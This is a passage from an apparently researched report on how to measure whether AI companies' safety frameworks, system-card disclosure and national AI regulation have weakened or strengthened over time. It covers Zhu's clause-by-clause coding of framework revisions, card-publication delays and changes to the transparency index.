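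There is some evidence of a real gap in testing. The reviewers noted that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model they graded. These trials compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The Winter 2025 edition had already called the missing trial at Anthropic a deterioration. A missing trial is better evidence than a lower grade because anyone can check whether a later system card includes a trial.

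The institute could measure drift in its grading directly by having its current panel regrade some of the old evidence. If reviewers gave Google DeepMind's Winter 2025 evidence 1.90 instead of the original 2.08, 0.18 points of any apparent decline would come from the reviewers. This would take fairly little work because the institute publishes its evidence sheets, although editors would need to remove dates and model names.

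The panel's general outlook matters less for measuring change. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own safeguards. Both could make grades too low, but they would cause a downward trend only if the panel's views had become stricter.

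### What a written promise can hide

SaferAI's scores measure whether a promise exists and how clearly the company states it, but not whether the promise is a good one. A company can score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for promising an outside audit even if it then chooses a weak auditor.

The scores also don't measure whether a company does what it says. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, although it had committed to sharing test results. xAI's framework still scored 75% for reporting risks to the public. The scores can also understate how careful a company is, because a careful company that writes little down will score badly.

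New laws make frameworks harder to score. According to the Future of Life Institute, five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, so companies have a reason to write long frameworks but avoid firm promises in them.

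A company may also spread its promises over several documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues chose to score its older policy because it was more comprehensive.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−, and reviewers praised its detailed definitions, thresholds and outside reviews. The criticism and the higher grade are compatible, because a company can explain much more in its framework about how it assesses risk while committing to less.

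The withdrawal may not have made Anthropic less careful. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments it won't follow. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, the old promise earned it points for a precaution that didn't exist, and a lower score for removing the promise would not reflect any real loss of caution.

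## Comparing versions of safety frameworks clause by clause

To catch weakened promises that a framework's total score hides, researchers can take each promise in one version and look for its counterpart in the next. Zhu (2026) did this in *Silent Revision* for the seven companies that had published at least two versions: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu also asked whether someone who read only a company's own description of a revision would learn what had changed.

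### How the tracing works

The unit of comparison is a single commitment, which is any statement that commits a company to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A plain description of what the company does counts as the strongest kind. Zhu left out definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests.

Each commitment gets one of six labels. A commitment in the earlier version is "retained" if nothing important changed, "strengthened" if it became more demanding, "weakened" if it became less demanding, and "removed" if it has no counterpart in the new version. It is "relocated" if it survives only in another company document or among the framework's nonbinding recommendations. A commitment that appears only in the new version is labeled "added". If a commitment became stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu counts it as weakened.

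A change is material if it alters at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how firm the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. For example, Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve, which is a material weakening. Firmness has four levels, from strongest to weakest: "must" and "will", "intend" and "aim", "may" and "consider", and "recommend". Rewording at the same strength is not material. Dropping an item from a list is material if "including" introduces the list, but usually not if "for example" does.

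Zhu then compared each material change with the company's account of the revision, such as an announcement or a changelog, which is a list of changes. A change is announced if the account would tell a reader that this commitment, or a recognizable group it belongs to, had moved in this direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment or its group but not the direction or substance of the change, and silent if the account mentions neither. This produces two rates:

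Strict silent revision rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient silent revision rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's 2025 revision, for example, had 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and made 10 silently. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 24 out of 42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 10 out of 42, or 24%.

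### What changed and what companies disclosed

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Companies had published an account of the changes for eight of these pairs, which contained 392 material changes. On the strict count, 64% of these changes were silent, and on the lenient count, 30% were. For about a third of them, then, the company mentioned the general subject but didn't say what had changed.

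Companies materially changed 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these (75%). Weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve pairs of versions.

In October 2024, Anthropic weakened a commitment in its safety framework without mentioning the change in the changelog. The first version committed Anthropic to pause scaling up its models whenever its safety procedures could not keep pace. The passage that Zhu treats as the counterpart in the second version commits the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". This comparison may overstate the weakening, because a narrower promise to pause training stayed in the framework until February 2026, when Anthropic openly withdrew it and explained why at length.

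On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the rates were close, at 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned the subject of the change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but they were less likely to make the direction clear for weakenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe new measures. The strict difference is statistically significant if every change is independent, but the changes come from only eight revisions. OpenAI's included two strengthenings, so reclassifying one would move its rate of silent strengthenings from 50% to 0% or 100%.

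Both rates exclude xAI because it published no account of any of its four revisions, so there was nothing to compare with the text. Any company that explained none of its revisions would be excluded in the same way. If xAI's 88 material changes were counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

### The missing "2x"

A single sentence can change substantially between versions of a framework, as Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research shows. Under version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025), a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 (September 2025) requires that the model "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

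Google made three edits here. It removed the only number, so readers can no longer tell whether a 30% speedup would count as substantial or whether the speed would have to double.

It also replaced a fixed baseline with one that can change. Suppose AI progress ran at a rate of 1 from 2020 to 2024, 1.5 for the next two years and 2.1 in the year after that. The last rate is more than double the old baseline but only 40% above the rate in the two years before it, and "historical rates" could refer to either.

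Finally, Google dropped "can", so a model that could speed up research but has not yet done so no longer reaches the threshold. This may be the most important of the three edits, although neither study that recorded the passage comments on it.

Stelling and colleagues noted that the number and the dates had been removed, and gave Google DeepMind lower scores for how it defines its thresholds and the risk it will accept. Zhu coded the change as a weakened threshold. Under Zhu's coding rules, removing an example is immaterial unless it changes the framework's rule. Even if "2x" was only an example, removing it probably did change the rule, because nothing else indicated how much "substantially" meant.

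Google's announcement of the new version, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), describes the threshold definitions as "sharpened". A reader would learn that Google had revised its thresholds, but not that this one had become vaguer. Zhu therefore coded the change as partially announced, so it raises the strict rate but not the lenient one.

The change does not necessarily lower the standard. In version 3.0, Google explains that it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can use its own progress as evidence of whether a model is near the threshold. Watching real research may well be more reliable than testing what a model could do in theory. That is a reason to drop "can", but it does not explain why Google also dropped the number, which would have made its own record easier to judge. A model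 now has to do more before the safeguards apply, but Google kept the recommended security level for models that reach the threshold and extended its safety reviews to their large-scale use inside the company.

Other edits in the same revision are easier to classify. Google had promised that its safety case, the written argument that a model's risks are low enough, "will be updated" after release. Google changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues also noted that Google replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible.

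They also found that version 3.0 lets Google consider rivals' models when it decides on a release, because a new model adds little risk if similar ones are already available with few safeguards. They wrote that version 2.0 had no such provision. That seems right for releases, but version 2.0 already let Google adjust its recommended security levels if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available ones. A coder who misses that passage will record the version 3.0 provision as a new exception, when it could be recorded as an extension of an old one.

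### From "would" to "may" at xAI

Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had weakened the wording of its commitments more broadly. Its February 2025 framework often used "would" for the company's commitments, while the August version used "may". For example, a commitment to "immediately" notify law enforcement of an imminent threat became "we may notify". These changes lowered xAI's scores for outside testing, escalation procedures and sharing information with other organizations.

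The February text was less firm than the word "would" suggests. It was a draft, and xAI (2025) listed notifying law enforcement among several steps it would "potentially" take. The draft covered only models not yet in development. It also did not set the scores models would have to meet on safety tests, giving figures such as 15% or 50% only as examples.

Some of the August wording was no weaker than the draft's. The draft described thresholds and procedures that "could be used", and xAI (2025) describes ones that xAI "may utilize". Both phrases are on the same step of Zhu's scale. The clearest loss is the draft's promise that xAI "will subject Grok" to attacks on its safeguards by internal and external testers. Both studies found that the commitment to use external testers had been removed.

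Between these two versions, Zhu counted 17 commitments that were weakened, removed or relocated, 10 that were strengthened and 7 that were added. Stelling and colleagues found the same overall direction, but their list of weakened promises omits the 17 commitments that were strengthened or added.

A later edit removed a limit that anyone could check. By December 2025, xAI had committed to releasing models only if they lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure. In June 2026, xAI replaced this lenient but numerical limit with general criteria for acceptable risk.

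### What the 75% counts

The 75% figure covers only existing commitments that companies changed. It leaves out the 173 commitments they added and those they kept the same. With the additions included, weakenings make up 230 of 479 material changes, or 48%. Of the roughly 537 commitments in the earlier versions, companies weakened, removed or relocated 43%, kept 43% and strengthened 14%.

Which percentage to use depends on the question. A reader who wants to know whether a published promise is likely to last can ignore additions, because a new promise about paperwork doesn't restore an old one about testing. Judging whether frameworks have become more demanding overall requires including additions, but a new promise to "consider" a precaution then counts as much as a new promise to take it.

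The results differ greatly between companies, as the table calculated from Zhu's counts shows. "Weakened" here includes removed and relocated commitments.

| Company | Existing commitments changed | Of these, weakened | Commitments added | Weakened, without additions | Weakened, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 117 | 103 | 48 | 88% | 62% |
| OpenAI | 32 | 30 | 10 | 94% | 71% |
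| Google DeepMind | 39 | 23 | 19 | 59% | 40% |
| Meta | 24 | 11 | 57 | 46% | 14% |
| Microsoft | 13 | 9 | 8 | 69% | 43% |
| Naver | 15 | 11 | 9 | 73% | 46% |
| xAI | 66 | 43 | 22 | 65% | 49% |
| All seven | 306 | 230 | 173 | 75% | 48% |

Anthropic accounts for almost half of the weakenings, but leaving it out lowers the 75% figure only to 67%. Meta accounts for a third of the additions. Naver's count of additions is too high because only a summary of its first framework is public, so some commitments that look new may have been in the full version.

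Every commitment counts equally, regardless of how much protection it provides. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause training counts as one weakening, and so does Microsoft's decision to discuss its framework every twelve months instead of every six. Meta's 2026 revision looks like the most protective in the table, with 57 additions and 11 weakenings, but one of those weakenings changed the response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical effect of that change is uncertain, since Meta still promises not to release such a model unless safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. A future study could weight commitments by importance, using ratings that experts give before they learn how each commitment changed.

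The share of weakenings falls only from 75% to 70% if Zhu leaves out the commitments that became both stricter and looser. But the silent revision rates depend heavily on how finely the study divides the text, because a changelog that mentions a whole section in one line may miss several separate commitments in it. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%.

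### Coding by AI models

Claude models, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the sample, helped with the first round of coding and ran all the reliability checks. The coding shows no obvious bias toward Anthropic, which has the second-highest share of weakenings in the table. But only a comparison with human coders could rule out a modest bias, and no human coded the commitments independently of Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested.

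Zhu checked 244 of the 710 codings individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 found one error. New runs of the model then gave different results for some codings, and Zhu rechecked 249. These later corrections lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how specific a company's account must be to count as mentioning a commitment.

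Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on the outcomes was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On whether the company had announced a change, agreement was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The finding that companies mostly weakened the promises they changed is therefore more reliable than the findings about disclosure. Models from the same family may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated coders. Zhu has released the sample and instructions so that people can repeat the exercise.

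### What a changelog or marked-up text adds

Stelling and colleagues argue that unless companies publish changelogs and give reasons for their changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or loosened its promises. A long explanation may not help much. By Zhu's strict count, Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision had more than 14,000 words and left 67% of the material changes unmentioned. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and left 48% unmentioned, the lowest share among the eight revisions. A low share was more closely related to the number of separate items in an account than to its length, but eight cases are too few to establish a pattern.

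A short changelog can also be selective. The one in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has six items, including a higher security level and a glossary, and none describes a loosening. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new text, the revision improves the framework overall. Zhu's count of 10 commitments strengthened, 11 added and 6 weakened also suggests an improvement. But on the strict count, Google identified none of the six weakenings in its account of the changes. Comparing the texts also reveals a small edit that the changelog omits. Google used to promise that the framework "will be updated at least once a year" and now promises only that it "will be reviewed".

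OpenAI's 2025 changelog disclosed the clause on rivals' safeguards but omitted a new footnote. Under that footnote, modified versions of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

A redline is a marked-up text that shows every insertion and deletion, so a company cannot leave an edit out. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest, which was in February 2026. Zhu traced one of these five revisions in full and found 61 commitments and five material changes, all of them marked in the redline. Anthropic's written accounts of the same revision did not fully identify two of those changes. But the redline also marked trivial edits, such as a new date, and included no reasons for the changes. A redline would be less useful for a complete rewrite, because most of the text would be marked.

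Readers who have both versions of a framework can make their own redline with ordinary software. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its separate compliance framework, so readers can see its changelog but cannot check it against those versions. Companies also sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them trivial. But in early 2025, Meta deleted a few words from the scope of its framework, which then no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones. Researchers who rely on version numbers would miss this change, so they need to save a dated copy of each file.

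Only the company can explain why it made a change. European and Californian rules now require some explanation of revisions, and Zhu proposes that companies also list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Under this proposal, Google would have stated that it had removed the "2x" and the 2020–2024 baseline from its research threshold, that a model now had to have already accelerated research to meet it, and that the threshold was therefore harder to reach. Google could then have explained why it thought the change was safe.

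## How promptly and fully companies publish safety information

Companies also differ in how openly they report on individual models. Companies now commonly publish system cards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and some laws now require developers to share information about risks. Researchers can measure how soon after a model's release its card appears and how much information it contains.

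The delay looks simple to calculate:

Delay = date of first system card − date of first public access

In practice, both dates can be uncertain. Companies often release a model in stages, and they replace old cards with new ones.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public. It began charging developers for a preview version on April 4, published a six-page model card on April 16, and made the model generally available on June 17. The model card's delay depends on which of the three versions counts as the release.

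| Stage | Date | Time until first card |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental version | March 25 | 22 days |
| Paid preview | April 4 | 12 days |
| General release | June 17 | Card came 62 days earlier |

Google had not yet published the model card when Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. They said Google appeared to have broken its promises. Google had agreed at the White House in 2023 to publish a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than the state of the art, and it made similar pledges in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming".

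Google said in its defense that the release was experimental and that a fuller report would come with the final version. It had planned to publish one detailed technical report per model family, after general release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The same approach seems to explain why Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists no card for an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released "as an experimental model only", according to the page.

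Google's defense is weaker because it offered the model to the public, rather than to a few hundred testers, and advertised it as beating competitors. Calling a model experimental doesn't change how people can misuse it. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. By that definition, the model card was 22 days late. Google told Nolan that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5, so the delay is not evidence that Google skipped the tests.

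Google's own list now shows only the card's last update, on June 27, 2025, so calculating the delay from that list gives 94 days.

### Late cards and missing cards

OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2, 2025, to subscribers paying $200 a month. It published the system card on February 25, the day it extended access to its cheaper plans. The first users therefore had access for 23 days before the card came out, while most of the others got access the same day it did.

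OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, released that April, because the model was "not a frontier model". It pointed out that its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. The decision is consistent with the White House pledge, which covered only models that advanced the state of the art. But this reasoning lets the company decide which of its models are advanced enough to need a safety report.

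xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noticed the next day that it had no model card, and it still had none on July 17, when Nolan (2025) published *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) was "last updated" on August 20, so an earlier version may have existed. The delay was at least 8 days and at most 42.

The table counts from the first public access, even if users had to pay for it.

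| Model | First public access | First system card | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 14, 2023 | Same day | 0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 5, 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None planned | – |
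| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 22, 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | By August 20, 2025 | 8 to 42 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | November 17, 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 5, 2026 | Same day | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | February 17, 2026 (beta) | By April 7, 2026 | Up to 49 |
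| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 19, 2026 | Same day | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | March 5, 2026 | Same day | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | July 8, 2026 | By July 14, 2026 | Up to 6 |

The longest delay was for GPT-4o in 2024, a year before journalists began writing about companies backsliding on safety reports. A series starting with GPT-4 would show OpenAI getting worse and then better, while one starting with GPT-4o would show only improvement.

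Google and OpenAI have become more prompt, but it is hard to credit California's SB 53, which has required a report at deployment only since January 1, 2026. OpenAI had already published GPT-5's card on launch day in August 2025, and Google did the same for Gemini 3 Pro in November. Both may have been preparing for new rules or trying to avoid more criticism. Anthropic says it normally publishes cards at launch, so it had no room for a similar improvement.

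xAI's record became worse after the law took effect. It had published same-day cards for Grok 4 Fast in September 2025 and Grok 4.1 in November. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated April 7, seven weeks after the public beta began, and notes that the model was already available in xAI's consumer apps. However, Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* page gives April 14 as the release date for business customers there, a week after the card. Grok 4.5 followed on July 8, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026), and its card is dated six days later.

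The table's only Meta model is Llama 4, so it cannot show whether Meta has promptly published safety information for newer models such as Muse Spark 1.1, released in July 2026.

Missing cards are a bigger problem for the measure than late ones. The average delay for OpenAI's two cards from 2025 in the table is 11.5 days. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, but if it had published one after 60 days, its average would have risen to almost 28 days. A company can therefore get a better average by not publishing a card than by publishing it late. A better measure is the share of releases that had a card on the first day, which is one in three for these OpenAI releases.

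This requires deciding what counts as a separate release. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the more powerful Pro version, according to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. In the comments, the post's defenders conceded that Pro might be better described as a new "system" than a new model. A strict count of models would then record no omission, even though Pro's extra abilities could make it more dangerous and the published tests would not have measured them. Google's list similarly includes Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but has no separate entry for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

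### How much a card contains

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute counted the pages in companies' system cards, or in their technical reports where there was no card.

| Model | Total pages | Pages on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (Anthropic, two models) | 122 | 36 |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 31.5 | 16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17 | 8 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 14.5 | 1 |
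| Grok 3 (xAI) | No card found | – |

A report's length is a poor guide to how much safety information it contains. DeepSeek's report was longer than Google's Gemini model card but had nothing on safety tests. Length can also change after publication, as it did when Google expanded the Gemini card from its original six pages.

Meta published Llama 4's card on time, but the card's single page on severe risks mentioned expert testing without details or numerical results. Google's card was three weeks late, but the version the institute reviewed included numerical results on biological, chemical and cyber risks and on AI research. Which company ranks first therefore depends on whether the ranking measures promptness or content.

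Counting safety terms is no more reliable, because vague warnings also raise the count. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the developer tested it or when its safeguards fail.

Comparing the tests a company reports for successive models is more informative. The institute listed four kinds of biology test for o3. In its November 2025 review, it listed six for GPT-5, including one on real laboratory errors and an outside evaluation by SecureBio. This is evidence that OpenAI's reporting on biology became fuller, though it does not show how difficult the new tests were.

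The same comparison gives a mixed result for xAI. The Grok 4.20 card has 8 pages and is mostly about safety. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published under the company's new trading name, has 22 pages, but its stated primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. About nine pages cover coding, office work and other abilities, and about seven cover safety. The new card includes tests of AI research ability, which the Future of Life Institute had found missing at xAI, although it presents them largely as a selling point. But it has no section on whether Grok would sabotage the people it works for, which the older card covered with an audit.

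### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of completeness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. The researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its flagship model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

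The 17-point fall overstates how much companies changed, because the index did not cover the same companies in both years. The table shows the nine companies it scored in both years.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
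| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

In this matched comparison, the average fell by 6.1 points, about a third of the overall drop. The other two-thirds came from companies entering and leaving the index. The five that left averaged about 63 points in 2024, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 in 2025.

However, large gains by IBM and Writer, which are not frontier developers, raised the matched average. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, the companies at the center of the dispute about safety standards, lost 13.5 points on average, a fall not much smaller than the headline figure.

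The researchers also changed how they collected information. In 2024, all nine companies filled in their own reports, and companies used these reports to make new information public on an average of 16.6 questions each. In 2025, Anthropic and Mistral did not submit reports, so the researchers wrote them from public documents. Across the whole 2025 index, companies whose reports the researchers wrote scored about half as high as the rest. Some of Mistral's 37-point loss may come from this change. The seven companies that wrote their own reports both times lost an average of only 1.9 points.

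The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Refusing to submit one can be a retreat from openness, but a missing report does not necessarily mean that a company refused to cooperate. Wan and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic worked extensively with them after receiving its initial score.

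### New questions and withdrawn answers

The 2025 edition kept only 9 of the earlier questions unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55 new ones. Many questions became harder. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, and even a phrase as vague as "text generation" might count towards that. Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. To earn credit for a reproducible test, it has to publish the code and prompts.

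A few questions became easier, though Wan and colleagues say one of their aims was to set a higher standard. Companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of training data, and if they lack some information, they can earn a point by naming the supplier that holds it.

Google's score fell from 47 to 41, but the questions also changed, so we can't tell from the two scores whether Google disclosed less. The researchers could find out by scoring its 2025 disclosures on the 2024 questions. A result below 47 would mean Google had become less open by the 2024 standard, and the difference between that result and 41 would be the net effect of the new questions.

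Small changes in score could also come from judgment calls. In 2025, two researchers independently scored every answer and initially disagreed on 138 of 1,300, or about 11 per company. They settled these disagreements by discussion, but a different pair might have settled some differently, so Amazon's loss of two points is too small to interpret.

The strongest evidence of a real decline is that companies have stopped disclosing some facts they once disclosed, which a change in the questions cannot explain. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens. Neither repeated its disclosure in 2025. Meta had published the type and number of chips it used, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type and the total hours of use.

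Few of these facts are very informative about safety, but two other omissions are more relevant. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse and when OpenAI suspended or banned users, while its card for o3 had much less on enforcement. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behavior it tried to prevent in Llama 2, such as help with terrorism or self-harm, but published no similar list for Llama 4. Both companies may still have had such policies, but outsiders had less information to judge them by.

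Mistral also lost a point for switching from an open model to a closed one, because one question is whether anyone can download the model. Closing a model makes it less transparent but can also reduce the risk of misuse, since users cannot remove its safeguards.

The index covers much more than safety. Only 10 of its 100 questions belong to the groups on the model's risks and on the safeguards built into it, although others touch on safety, such as those on incident reporting. A company's score also depends on whether it publishes information such as its water use and training costs. The question closest to the purpose of a system card is whether the company tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only 4 of 13 companies earned that point: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

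These qualifications can get lost when others cite the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) mentions the new criteria in its text but not in its title. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) later reported that transparency "declined in 2025 after improving the previous year". That is fair for most of the frontier developers in the index, but the 17-point figure is not a reliable measure of how much they declined.

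### Good disclosure and good safety

A company can fully describe a weak test. xAI's card for Grok 4.20, for example, reports that the model solved 53% of the challenges in CyBench, a public set of hacking exercises. Because this did not exceed what the best rival models could do, xAI concluded that Grok did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk. The card describes the method clearly, but a single set of exercises provides little evidence about real attacks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting tests, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing, although the score measures only how complete the documentation is.

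A system card can also be late because the testing was thorough. Outside experts were still testing GPT-4o more than a month after its release, so a card published on launch day would have missed some of their findings. OpenAI could have published a first version in May and updated it in August. The later results made the card more complete but came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

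Poor disclosure is weak evidence of poor safety. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores how well companies disclose changes to models after release, treats a low score as a lack of public evidence, not as proof of misconduct. A careful company may publish little to protect trade secrets, but customers and regulators then have to trust its account of what it did.

Disclosure is most useful when it includes results that embarrass the company. In August 2025, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1 about a week after publishing its 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that the model's own card reported a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it expected people to use the model mainly for coding. Publishing the card counts in xAI's favor on any measure of disclosure, and it also let outsiders see that xAI had released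 a model above its own limit.

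## Indices that compare AI regulation across countries

Governments can lower safety standards too, by repealing rules or no longer enforcing them. A study of regulation over time needs a score for each country and year. Several organizations publish indices that compare countries' AI policies and seem to provide such scores, but the indices measure very different things, and a country that leads one can rank well down the list in another.

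### What five indices count

The simplest method is to count laws. For its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI counted the AI-related laws that national legislatures in the G20 passed from 2016 to 2025. The country totals add up to 96, with none in 2016 and 11 in 2025. Stanford HAI changed its method after the previous edition, so the new yearly figures should be comparable with one another but not with older ones. It also tracks how many countries have a national AI strategy, but treats this as a sign of intent because the data cover what governments published, not what they did afterwards.

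The Global Index on Responsible AI scores 135 countries out of 100. According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance's announcement of the second edition, a local expert in each country collected evidence on policies, whether the government had carried them out, the work of civil society, and enabling conditions. The average score was about 35. The evidence covers November 2023 to September 2025, although the center scheduled the launch for July 2026. The second edition separates written policy from implementation more strictly than the first, so a change in a country's total score may come partly from the new method. The number of topics that national policies cover is easier to track over time, and its average rose from 8.2 to 11.1 in richer "Global North" countries and from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South.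 Policies gained breadth more than legal force, since 164 of 215 recent policies were nonbinding.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) focuses more on the most capable models. Its writing group, drawn from Chinese institutions, checked 130 yes-or-no facts about each of 24 countries, such as whether the law requires developers to report incidents. The group used published rules to convert the answers into 22 grades per country, from S (highest) to D (lowest). About two-thirds of the countries earned an S or an A for setting technical standards, but only about a quarter did for incident reporting and a fifth for controls on deployment. The assessment covers laws and institutions as of August 31, 2026. It is the first edition, so there are no past scores, and it deliberately gives no country totals or ranking.

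Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) propose a more careful method in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, but they have not yet scored any country in full. They designed it with eight jurisdictions in mind, including the United States, the European Union and China. Evaluators first list every official document that qualifies as of a fixed date. They then score the parts of 25 criteria from 1 (no provision) to 5 (a fully specified provision) and cite the text behind each score. When a policy changes, they create a new version and keep the old one, which would make later comparisons much easier.

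The AI Regulation Map covers the most countries, 196. Ria, a software engineer in Chile, runs it alone and uses the AI model Claude to research countries each month and score them from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. An overall "maturity" score combines three of these: the status of regulation, the range of policy tools and the level of enforcement. Ria keeps old versions of the data, but they are hard to compare because a 5 always means the level of the two or three most advanced jurisdictions at the time. The EU currently sets the top level for the status of regulation. If the leading jurisdictions tighten their rules, another country's score can fall even if its own laws haven't changed.

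### The United States, the European Union and China

Stanford HAI and the Global Center on AI Governance both publish figures for the United States and China but not for the EU as a whole, so the table shows some of the EU's largest members instead.

| Jurisdiction | National AI laws, 2016–2025 (Stanford HAI) | Score out of 100 (Global Center on AI Governance) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 53.3 |
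| European Union | France 10, Italy 9, Germany 5 | Italy 72.7, France 70.3 |
| China | 1 | 43.6 |

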